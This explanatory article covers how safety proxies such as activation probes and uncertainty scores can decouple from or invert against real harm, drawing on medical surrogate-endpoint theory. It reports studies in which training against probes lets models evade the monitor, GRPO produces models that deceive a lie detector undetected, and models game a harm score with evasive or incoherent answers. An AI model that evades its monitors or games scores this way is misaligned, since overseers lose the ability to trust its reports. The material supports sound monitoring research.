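# Why a safety measure that works for one training method can mislead for another

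## Safety proxies, interventions and what it means for a proxy to invert

A safety proxy is a measurement that AI developers use to judge whether a model has become safer when measuring safety itself is impossible or too expensive. Researchers usually validate a proxy on models changed in one way, and it can fail on models changed in another. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained the language model Mistral-7B in two ways to give fewer harmful answers. They checked both results with the same small classifier, which uses the model's internal state to score how harmful an answer is. After one kind of training, the classifier still scored a harmful answer as more harmful than a safe one about 85% of the time. After the other, it did so only 30% of the time, so it usually scored the harmful answer as less harmful than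 the safe one.

The *target property* is what a developer cares about, such as how often a model gives harmful or dishonest answers. A *proxy* is something the developer measures instead because it takes less work or is available sooner. An *intervention* is any deliberate change to the model, such as a fine-tuning method, a penalty in the reward, a filter on the training data, or a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state).

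Experiments rarely measure the target property itself. Researchers often score it with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that rates from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with a harmful request, but ratings on a hundred test prompts don't directly measure harm to people. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and warns that halving a toxicity score need not halve actual harm. So an experiment that compares a proxy with its "target" is mostly comparing one measurement with another that is more direct but takes more resources.

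### Probes, uncertainty scores and behavioural tests

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and a *probe* is a small classifier that reads a concept such as harmfulness from them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

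score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, and the weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) fitted their harmfulness probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign answers. They gave every token the label of its answer and counted a score above zero as harmful. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far along that direction a token's activation lies. A simpler way to find such a direction is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation on safe answers from the average on harmful ones.

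An *uncertainty score* is a number that a developer computes from the model's probabilities, repeated samples or stated confidence to try to spot answers that are likely to be wrong. The simplest is perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probability to the tokens of its own answer. If it gives each token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses perplexity as its baseline for detecting hallucinations (false or invented content) in a small Llama model's answers to commonsense questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes another score, discrete semantic entropy. The developer samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing regardless of wording, and computes the entropy of the group sizes. If four answers all mean "Paris", the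 entropy is zero, and if three mean "Paris" and one means "Lyon", it is 0.81 bits.

*Calibration* is a separate and stricter requirement for such scores. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. A score can distinguish right answers from wrong ones well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every confidence is 20 points too high.

A behavioural test gives the model a set of prompts and grades its responses, for example by measuring the share of harmful requests it refuses, without examining or changing its internals. This looks closest to the target property, but the result covers only the prompts someone thought to write. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks in their review test only risks defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates.

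### Scoring a detector

The usual yardstick for a detector is the *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random bad case above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe scores two harmful and two safe answers, once on the original model and once after some training:

| Answer | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
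| Harmful B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Safe C | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Safe D | 0.1 | 0.4 |

There are four ways to pair a harmful answer with a safe one. Before training, the harmful answer scores higher in three of them (A over C, A over D, B over D), so the AUROC is 0.75. After training, it scores higher in only one (A over D), so the AUROC is 0.25. The average score over all four answers also drops, from 0.50 to 0.45, so a developer who watched only the average would see a slight improvement.

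AUROC has the advantage that it doesn't require a threshold for raising the alarm, but using a detector does, and the choice of threshold matters a good deal. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a lie detector from a linear probe on a model's middle layer. As they raised the permitted rate of false alarms from zero to 25%, the share of lies it caught rose from about 35% to 99.8%.

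After an intervention, a researcher can score two kinds of probe. The *original probe* is fitted before training and used unchanged. To make a *refitted probe*, the researcher runs labelled answers through the trained model and fits new weights to the new activations. In the failed case from Fel and colleagues, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, while refitted probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. A linear probe could still find the information in the activations, but the old weights no longer matched. A high score for a refitted probe is therefore no evidence that a monitor already in use still works. Refitting also requires labelled examples, which a developer may not have for the behaviour in question.

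### The training methods that recur

*Supervised fine-tuning* is the simplest intervention. The developer collects example answers and adjusts the model's weights to make each next token in them more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this token-by-token update with methods that compare whole answers as better or worse.

Preference optimisation belongs to the latter group. Its data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The common version is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For each answer in a pair, DPO takes the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and that of a frozen reference model, usually the starting point. The loss for the pair is

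−log σ( β × [log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model keeps to the reference. Lowering the loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The model writes nothing during this training, since the pairs already exist.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and each one receives a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the answers' scores are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes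 answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The reward is itself "at best a proxy objective", in Lambert's words.

GRPO trains on fresh samples, so the model can produce kinds of answer that no dataset contains, including ones that earn a high reward for the wrong reason. This difference from DPO can determine how deceptive the trained model becomes. When Cundy and Gleave used their lie detector to help label training data, some GRPO runs produced models that deceived more than 85% of the time without detection, while DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

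Most reinforcement learning of this kind includes a *KL penalty*, which keeps the model near its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. Training then maximises

reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and without the penalty the model being trained may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. Researchers can choose which text the penalty applies to. Libon and colleagues computed theirs on ordinary, harmless exchanges, which limits changes to general behaviour while leaving answers to harmful requests freer to change.

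A probe's score can enter the training objective either attached or detached. With an *attached* score, training can lower the score by changing the activations that the probe reads, even if the text stays the same. With a *detached* score, training can lower it only by changing which outputs the model produces. One of the two Mistral-7B runs used an attached score and the other a detached one, and the attached run made the original probe unreliable.

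### Decoupling, effect inversion and ranking inversion

People describe a proxy that has gone wrong as "broken", "gamed" or "inverted" more or less interchangeably. The words cover three different situations.

*Decoupling* means that the proxy changes, or stays the same, without carrying information about the target property. For example, when Libon and colleagues trained models against a fixed probe, the probe penalty fell to zero, meaning the probe no longer detected anything harmful, but StrongREJECT scores stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe they tried.

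The proxy can also barely change while the model gets worse. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure computer code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked it standard test questions unrelated to code. On those questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% at 20% insecure code and 25.0% at 90%.

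*Effect inversion* is the stronger claim that an intervention improves the proxy but worsens the target property, or the reverse. In medicine this is called the *surrogate paradox*, where a treatment improves a marker associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested whether a model that flatters its users less would also refuse more harmful requests, which treats sycophancy as a proxy for weak refusal. The intervention reduced sycophancy in three models, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same sycophantic answers. In the largest model, sycophancy fell by 62% but refusals rose by only 2.1% in relative terms, an increase that random interventions could match, so this is a case of decoupling. In the smallest model, refusals fell modestly, which has the form of an effect inversion, but a small decline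 in one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

Wang and colleagues also report a sharper reversal. Adding the direction they used to a finished model's activations raises sycophancy, but adding it during training and then removing it lowers sycophancy. Anyone who relied on the quick test on the finished model would wrongly predict that training this way increases sycophancy.

*Ranking inversion* happens when, within a single model, the proxy scores bad cases as better than good ones and the AUROC falls below 0.5, as in the attached run on Mistral-7B. Ranking inversion does not imply effect inversion. Training through a regularly refitted probe had sharply reduced harmful answers within the first 50 updates, so a developer would have been right to conclude that the model had become less harmful. But using the original probe to pick out the remaining harmful answers would have misled them.

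Success at one of these jobs does not guarantee success at the other. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves the related result that a measure can fully account for the outcome within every intervention and still be useless for predicting which interventions help. To make that prediction, a developer needs *trial-level surrogacy*, meaning that across many interventions the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the target property.

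Most reported failures are decoupling, and inversion is rarer. Even the probe on Mistral-7B, which did invert, was nearly useless for a long stretch first. In the attached runs on Mistral and a Llama model, the probe's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64 after 50 updates. It reached 0.30 only after 400, in one run with one random seed. This makes sense because many kinds of change can break a proxy's connection with the target, whereas inversion requires the connection to survive but run backwards. A probe with an AUROC of 0.30 is therefore more useful than one at 0.50, provided someone notices the inversion, because reversing its scores gives 0.70. Detecting the inversion requires labelled answers scored on the trained model, since the raw scores do not show which way the ranking runs.

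## How a proxy and the thing it stands for can move in opposite directions

The best-known effect inversion comes from cardiology. Heart attack survivors with ventricular premature beats (extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers) have a higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppress these beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea with encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

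*Preliminary report* (1989) describes a trial that recruited 2,309 patients for an opening phase to test the drugs. The investigators then randomised only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to either the active drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already shown the desired change in the proxy.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). Doctors had hoped to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but there were 33 of these in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In a later count of 1,498 patients, 63 had died in the drug group and 26 in the placebo group, and the mechanism behind the extra deaths was still unknown.

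A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, had a similar result, and *Outcome based subgroup analysis* uses it to show a further problem, that a proxy can mislead when some patients are missing from the measurement. Of 48 patients on the drug, 9 had died by the sixth week, against 1 of 47 on placebo. But among the patients still available for a heart recording, only 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, against 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic drug. Patients who had died could not be recorded, so the proxy covered only those who had survived and stayed in the study.

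### Prentice's criterion

Medical statisticians call this kind of proxy a surrogate endpoint. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a test of whether two treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. To make this checkable, Prentice required that the risk of the true outcome not depend on the treatment once the surrogate's history is known.

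Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, wrote out a simpler version for outcomes that either happen or don't:

P(T = 1 | S, X) = P(T = 1 | S)

Here T is the outcome, S is the surrogate and X is the treatment. If cholesterol is the surrogate for heart disease, patients with the same cholesterol level must have the same risk of heart disease whether they took the drug or the placebo. For a language model, answers with the same probe score must be equally likely to do harm whichever training method produced them. The surrogate must also be related to the outcome, because otherwise a coin toss could qualify.

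The reasoning behind the criterion is short. The overall risk under a treatment is an average over the possible values of the surrogate:

P(T = 1 | X) = Σ P(T = 1 | S, X) × P(S | X)

If the criterion holds, the first factor does not depend on X, so the treatment can affect the outcome only by changing how often each value of the surrogate occurs.

It is hard to confirm that a real surrogate meets Prentice's criterion. Freedman and colleagues tested cholesterol as a surrogate for heart disease, using a trial that followed 3,806 men for an average of 7.4 years, some of them on the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine. The drug's estimated effect on the log-odds of heart disease was −0.261 before adjusting for cholesterol and −0.131 after, so cholesterol seemed to explain about half of the benefit. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the data were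 consistent with the criterion. However, the 95% confidence interval for the share explained ran from 7% to 591%, which they called too wide to be useful.

Both papers tie a surrogate's validity to particular treatments. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may work as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice thought it impractical to look for a surrogate that works for every treatment. Freedman and colleagues allowed a surrogate validated for one exposure to serve for others that act through the same pathway. Similarly, a developer who has validated a probe on supervised fine-tuning needs some reason to think that reinforcement learning reduces harm in the same way before using the probe there.

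People can also generalize too broadly from evidence of failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's findings from recent heart-attack patients to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct data on those people.

Even a surrogate that satisfies Prentice's criterion can make the worse treatment look better, because the criterion concerns only whether treatments differ, not which one is better. Suppose that an answer is harmful exactly when its score is above 0.8, whatever method produced it. An intervention lowers the scores of nine answers from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises a tenth from 0.7 to 0.9. The mean score falls by 0.25, but the model now gives one harmful answer instead of none.

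Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. They showed that it can occur with surrogates that meet several of the standard definitions, even when the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome. The signs of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on the outcome therefore do not determine the sign of the treatment's overall effect on the outcome.

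The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele explained in 2013 how this can happen. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns his analysis into questions to ask about any surrogate. Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, rather than through the surrogate? Might another factor explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome?

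### A direct effect that outweighs the proxy

Suppose that a developer has found that harm and a probe's score are related as follows, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

change in harm = 0.5 × change in score + direct effect

The direct effect is whatever the intervention does to harm by other paths. Two training methods lower the score by the same amount:

| | Change in score | Effect through the score | Direct effect | Change in harm |
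|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Method B | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Method B might, for example, teach the model milder wording, which lowers the score and slightly reduces harm, but also weaken its tendency to refuse. A developer who had validated the probe only on methods like A would have found a perfect relationship between score and harm. They would expect B to reduce harm by 0.2, because they could not tell the two methods apart from the score. A direct effect of +0.2 on harm would cancel that reduction. If the direct effect were smaller, B would still help, though less than the developer expected.

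A direct effect undermines the proxy less if it is the same for every intervention. If every method added 0.1 to harm, the ones that lowered the score most would still be the best. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes this point about cancer drugs. Larger improvements in the surrogate can still predict longer survival when a drug's lethal toxicity is unrelated to its effect on the surrogate, but they may not predict it at all when the toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit. In the example above, a direct effect equal to half of each reduction in score would cancel the benefit exactly, so reductions in score would no longer predict changes in harm.

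The phrase "through the score" is also a simplification, because the score itself doesn't cause harm. It measures some state inside the model, and that state influences the answer. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, list this as one of the difficult cases for surrogates, where the variable that carries the effect is unobserved and the researcher has only stand-ins for it. An intervention can then change the stand-in without changing the state behind it, which is a particular worry when training optimises against a probe.

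A direct effect is the most natural explanation for the excess deaths in CAST, although the trial did not establish one. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in every randomised patient, at least initially. If suppressing the beats could only help and the drugs did nothing else, the worst possible result would have been no benefit. The deaths suggest that the drugs did something else that was dangerous, or that suppressing the beats was itself harmful in some patients.

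### A common cause of the proxy and the outcome

A proxy can also go with harm because a third factor influences both of them. The following invented case has no direct effect at all. A developer notices that answers containing safety warnings tend to be more harmful than answers without them, and starts to use warnings as a sign of harm. Half of the prompts are about dangerous topics and half about ordinary ones:

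| Topic | Share of answers with a warning | Harm with a warning | Harm without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary | 20% | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Within each topic, a warning reduces harm by 0.1. But most warnings appear on dangerous topics, so harm averages 0.40 for answers with warnings and 0.20 for answers without them. If the developer trains the model to stop giving warnings, the proxy falls from 50% to zero, but average harm rises from 0.30 to 0.35.

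The developer was right about the association but wrong about the direction of the causal effect. Comparing answers within each topic would have exposed the mistake. More data of the same kind would only have made the association look more certain. But a developer may not know which factor to separate out. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute the surrogate paradox to such unobserved factors.

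Margueritte and colleagues point out that randomising the treatment ensures a fair comparison between treatment and outcome but does not remove common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. They warn in particular against the common practice of predicting the outcome from a set of candidate surrogates and using the prediction as a surrogate. A developer who fits a probe to labelled answers does much the same, and the probe's weights may reflect anything that tends to accompany harm in those examples.

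Often the result is milder than an inversion. If the proxy has no causal effect on the outcome, changing the proxy won't change the outcome. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) cites the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which US regulators approved because it reduced visible plaque in the brain. According to the paper, later results showed no impact on patients' outcomes, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. That would be an example of decoupling, though these results don't establish its cause.

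### A proxy that improves where it does not matter

An average can hide the fact that an intervention works on the wrong cases. Take 100 test prompts. On 70 of them, the intervention lowers the score by 0.4 and harm does not change. On the other 30, it raises the score by 0.4 and harm rises by 0.2. The averages are:

mean change in score = (70 × −0.4 + 30 × 0.4) / 100 = −0.16

mean change in harm = (70 × 0 + 30 × 0.2) / 100 = +0.06

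The score affects harm only on the 30 prompts, where each additional point adds half a point of harm, the same rate as for method A. Averaged over all 100 prompts, each additional point adds 0.15 points of harm. A developer who multiplied this average by the mean change in score would predict that harm falls by 0.024, when it actually rises. This error can occur without a direct effect or a common cause.

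This kind of failure is plausible for language models because test sets mix very different requests. The model might already refuse the 70 prompts, in which case a lower score on them would reflect more polite refusals. Breaking down the scores by type of prompt would reveal the problem if the developer's categories happen to separate the 30 prompts from the 70.

*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines a related problem, in which a treatment harms more people on the true outcome than on the surrogate. The 100 prompts do not meet this definition, because the score and the harm get worse on the same 30. Method B would meet it if its effects were the same on every prompt, since harm would rise on all of them without the score rising on any.

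In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so the paper can only derive upper and lower bounds on the number of people harmed. Developers, by contrast, can give the same prompt to the original model and the trained one, several times each to average out chance, and see which prompts get worse responses after training. They still need a measure of harm that does not rely on the proxy.

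### Goodhart's law

Many people in AI would explain this with Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People usually take this as a warning about strong optimisation, with good reason, but how strongly a proxy is optimised is a separate matter from the direction in which it fails.

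Suppose first that the score equals true harm plus random error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A developer generates many candidate models and keeps the one with the lowest score. On average, half of that model's apparent advantage is real and half is luck. Choosing from a million candidates instead of ten makes the score overstate the advantage by a larger absolute amount, but it still lowers the chosen model's expected harm, so random error alone doesn't reverse progress.

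Stronger optimisation does cause an inversion if side effects grow faster than benefits. Let x be the reduction in score, and suppose that

change in harm = −0.5x + x²

With a reduction of 0.2, harm falls by 0.06. At 0.4 it falls by only 0.04, and at 0.6 it rises by 0.06. A developer who tested the proxy with small reductions would find that it worked, and would be misled only if they went on to make larger ones. Limits on optimisation, such as a KL penalty, are useful here. The penalty keeps the trained model near its starting point, which tends to keep x small.

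Method B lowers the score by exactly as much as method A does, so the amount of optimisation against the proxy cannot explain why A reduces harm and B increases it. If method B's effects scale evenly, applying it at half strength lowers the score by 0.2 and still raises harm by 0.05. CAST also involved little optimisation by the standards of machine learning, since the doctors were choosing among three drugs. Strong optimisation makes failure more likely, partly because it searches through more ways of changing the proxy and may find one with a bad side effect. But an inversion requires only that the new intervention work by a different causal route, which can happen on the first attempt.

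### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Statisticians have proposed several sets of conditions under which an improvement in the surrogate guarantees that the outcome does not get worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives one with three parts. S is the surrogate, Y is the outcome, higher values of both are better, and the superscripts 1 and 0 stand for treatment and control (a is either one):

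1. P(Yᵃ > y | Sᵃ = s) increases with s.
2. P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s.
3. P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s.

Better surrogate values must go with better outcomes. The treatment must increase the share of patients whose surrogate value is above every cut-off. Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated ones must do at least as well as untreated ones. For a harm score, lower is better, so the directions are reversed.

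The condition about the whole distribution rules out the earlier example with ten answers, where the average improved but one score rose to 0.9. It doesn't always rule out an intervention that improves the wrong cases. Suppose all 100 prompts start out equally harmful, the scores of the 70 fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and the scores of the 30 rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The number of prompts scoring 0.5 then drops from 70 to 30, and the distribution looks better at every cut-off. Only the condition comparing equal scores fails, because a score of 0.5 now goes with more harm than before. Method B and the removal of warnings fail the same condition. Checking that condition requires measuring harm after the intervention, which the developer wanted to avoid.

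Chen and colleagues proposed "consistent" surrogates, for which the signs of the two effects along the path predict the sign of the overall effect. Ju and Geng replaced averages with effects on whole distributions. According to Hsiao and colleagues, both approaches assume that the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. Both therefore offer no protection against a method like B. *Criteria for Multiple Surrogates* (Luo, Cai and Geng, 2019) considers criteria for several surrogates used together, which are more likely to cover every path from treatment to outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can test because they involve only observed data.

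This kind of test still requires a study in which someone measured the true outcome. Hsiao and colleagues call that study Study A, and they call the new study, which measures only the surrogate, Study B. Conditions that held in Study A protect Study B only if the surrogate and outcome are related in exactly the same way in both studies, an assumption they consider unrealistic. For a developer, Study A corresponds to the training method used to validate the proxy, and Study B corresponds to the new method.

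They instead ask how different the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome would have to be for the new treatment to do harm. They use Study A to estimate how the average outcome depends on the surrogate, separately for treated and untreated patients. They then generate many altered versions of these curves, apply each to the surrogate values from Study B, and count how often the treatment's estimated effect is negative. If slight alterations make the effect negative, the surrogate is a poor basis for a decision. The result depends on which alterations the researcher considers plausible, and for a new training method the researcher may have little evidence for choosing them. When results from many earlier interventions are available, researchers can estimate the risk from those results instead.

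Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, take a worst-case approach. No patient is ever observed both treated and untreated, so they consider a range of ways in which the treated and untreated results could be related, and choose the transformation of the surrogate that performs best under the least favourable one. If the data do not rule out that the surrogate and the outcome move in opposite directions, the method gives the surrogate little or no weight. The method can also extend a result to a new population, but only if patients with the same baseline characteristics respond in the same way there. In AI terms, a result could be extended to a new mix of prompts, but not to a new training method.

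The approach that best tolerates a bad surrogate is to measure the true outcome for some of the cases in the new study. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, compare estimates that rely on a version of Prentice's criterion with one that does not, and use the surrogate only where its expected gain in precision outweighs the estimated bias. When some outcomes are missing, the method assumes that, among cases with the same treatment, surrogate value and baseline characteristics, the chance that the outcome is measured doesn't depend on the outcome itself. A developer could meet this assumption by randomly choosing answers from the newly trained model and grading them directly for harm.

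## Training against a probe: the same score used as a reward and as a loss

A developer with a working harmfulness probe can also use it in training, by penalising the model whenever the probe's score is high. The probe takes little compute to run, scores every token, and saves the expense of having people grade answers. But the score can fall either because the model writes fewer harmful answers or because its activations change so that equally harmful answers score lower. Which happens depends partly on whether training uses the score as a reward or as a loss.

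### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose that the model gives answer y with probability π(y), and that the probe gives this answer a score s(y). Summed over all possible answers, the average score is

J = Σ π(y) × s(y)

Training lowers J by following its gradient, ∇J, which measures how J responds to a small change in each of the model's weights. Both π and s depend on the weights, so the product rule from calculus gives two terms:

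∇J = Σ s(y) × ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) × ∇s(y)

The term with ∇π changes which answers the model gives, making high-scoring ones rarer. The term with ∇s changes the activations the probe reads, so the same answer scores lower. Fel and colleagues derive a fuller version that scores an answer token by token, but it has the same two parts.

In an invented example, a harmful answer scores 2, a safe one scores −1, and the alarm goes off above zero. The model gives the harmful answer 60% of the time, so the average score is 0.8. If training cuts the share of harmful answers to 10%, the average falls to −0.7. If training instead leaves the share at 60% but shifts the activations until the harmful answer scores −0.5, the average is also −0.7. A developer who saw only the average couldn't tell these outcomes apart. In the second one, the alarm no longer goes off, although the harmful answer still scores higher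 than the safe one.

With an attached score, the gradient includes both the term with ∇s and the term with ∇π. To detach the score, the developer has the software treat it as a constant when calculating the gradient. This sets ∇s to zero, so only the term with ∇π remains. Training is then ordinary reinforcement learning with the probe's score as a negative reward. The model samples answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones less likely.

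With an attached term, the quickest way to lower a linear probe's score, w · h + b, is to move the activation h in the direction −w. Every penalised token therefore pushes the activation along the direction the probe uses to measure harm, whether or not the wording of the answer changes. A detached score provides no such gradient, so training depends on the model happening to sample a better answer.

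Detaching doesn't keep the activations fixed, however. Training changes the model's answers by changing its weights, which can also alter its activations. To keep that from affecting the reward, a developer can run the trained model's answers through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe to the copy's activations. Training can then affect the reward only by changing the answers' text.

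### Refitting the probe as the model changes

Libon and colleagues used attached scores throughout and varied whether they updated the probe. In some runs they kept it frozen. In others, after every change to the model, they ran the same labelled answers through the new model and fitted the probe's weights a little further. The frozen probes stopped detecting harm that was still there, because the scores of harmful and safe answers drifted down together until even the harmful ones fell below the threshold.

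Continuous updating worked much better. It substantially reduced harmful answers in Mistral-7B and in a Llama-3-8B model that had lost its tendency to refuse. It also made the reasoning model Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs when pressured. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several used together, and general ability stayed about the same.

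A lower harm score did not always mean a good answer, though. The models trained against harmfulness probes openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many, particularly from Mistral, were incoherent. Harm therefore fell partly because the models became less coherent. In the honesty runs, the model remained coherent and challenged false premises.

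Libon and colleagues then tested whether new linear probes, fitted to the trained models, could still detect the behaviour. They took the best result across layers. After training against a continuously updated linear probe, the AUROC for harmfulness was 0.87 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. For dishonesty it was 0.98, down from 0.99. They concluded that training had preserved the ability to monitor the model. Because these results all come from refitted probes, they don't show whether a monitor installed before training would still work.

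### The same score as a loss and as a reward

Fel and colleagues tested this two months later on the same two models, borrowing the training data and the attached method. Their runs lasted 50 updates, each with 32 harmful prompts. For the attached runs, the loss for each token was

max(0, 1 + score)

which stops pushing once the score is below −1. For the detached runs, each token's penalty was the harm score of the text from that point on, with distant tokens counting less. They tried both a linear probe and a difference-of-means direction as the source of the detached score.

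To check the original probe, they ran 1,000 held-out answers through each trained model and scored the activations. Since the answers were the same every time, AUROC could change only if the model represented them differently. The table gives the ranges across the two models after 50 updates. The harm score is the StrongREJECT rating on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Training method | Harm score | AUROC of original probe |
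|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70–0.71 | 0.87 |
| Attached, frozen probe | 0.53–0.62 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Attached, probe refitted after every update | 0.05–0.07 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Detached, direction read on a frozen copy | Below 0.05 within 20 updates | 0.84–0.86 |

The two attached methods damaged the original probe about equally, but one barely reduced harm and the other nearly eliminated it. A developer therefore has to measure separately whether the model became safer and whether the probe still works, because neither result can be inferred from the other.

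The frozen copy can't be the whole reason for the better result in the last row. When Fel and colleagues used the linear probe itself as a detached reward on the model's own activations, the original probe also stayed at 0.84 to 0.86 and harm fell quickly.

A further control was meant to isolate the direct gradient. It started with a penalty calculated by the frozen copy. This penalty could affect the trained model only through the probabilities of the model's tokens. The control then added the attached loss from the original probe. On Mistral, that probe's AUROC was 0.82 without the added loss and 0.67 with it. On Llama, the figures were 0.84 and 0.74. This is the best evidence that the second term of the gradient causes the damage, because the two versions differ only in the added loss. However, the added loss also increases the total pressure on the model, so the control doesn't completely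 separate the kind of pressure from the amount.

These harmfulness runs used one random seed per setting, so we don't know how much the numbers would vary on a repeat. But the pattern held at every penalty strength Fel and colleagues tried. The original probe ended between 0.52 and 0.74 in the attached runs, and between 0.81 and 0.86 in the runs with a reward from the frozen copy. Because these ranges don't overlap, a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the gap, though its exact size remains uncertain.

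They also trained the models without any probe, using DPO on answer pairs ranked by the StrongREJECT judge. The original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.86 on Mistral and 0.87 on Llama. Anyone who validated the probe on these DPO models would have found it almost as accurate as before training, and would have had no warning of what happens to it when its score is used as a loss.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had already found a similar split for toxic language. They used probe scores either as a loss in supervised fine-tuning or to choose preference pairs for DPO. The probe remained usable with DPO, and they concluded that this depends on the training method. When they retrained probes afterwards, the new probes were highly accurate again with either method.

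### What the better-behaved probe cost

At each model's best checkpoint, the detached reward reduced harm more than the attached loss did, but it also led to more refusals of safe prompts. The harm score fell to 0.01 with the detached reward, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 with the attached loss. (Checkpoints qualified only if they kept 95% of the model's general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts.) Models trained with the detached reward refused 14% to 20% of the safe prompts, compared with 2% to 10% for the attached loss. The much lower harm scores in the table for the attached loss came at a point where the models answered only 36% to 52% of the safe prompts.

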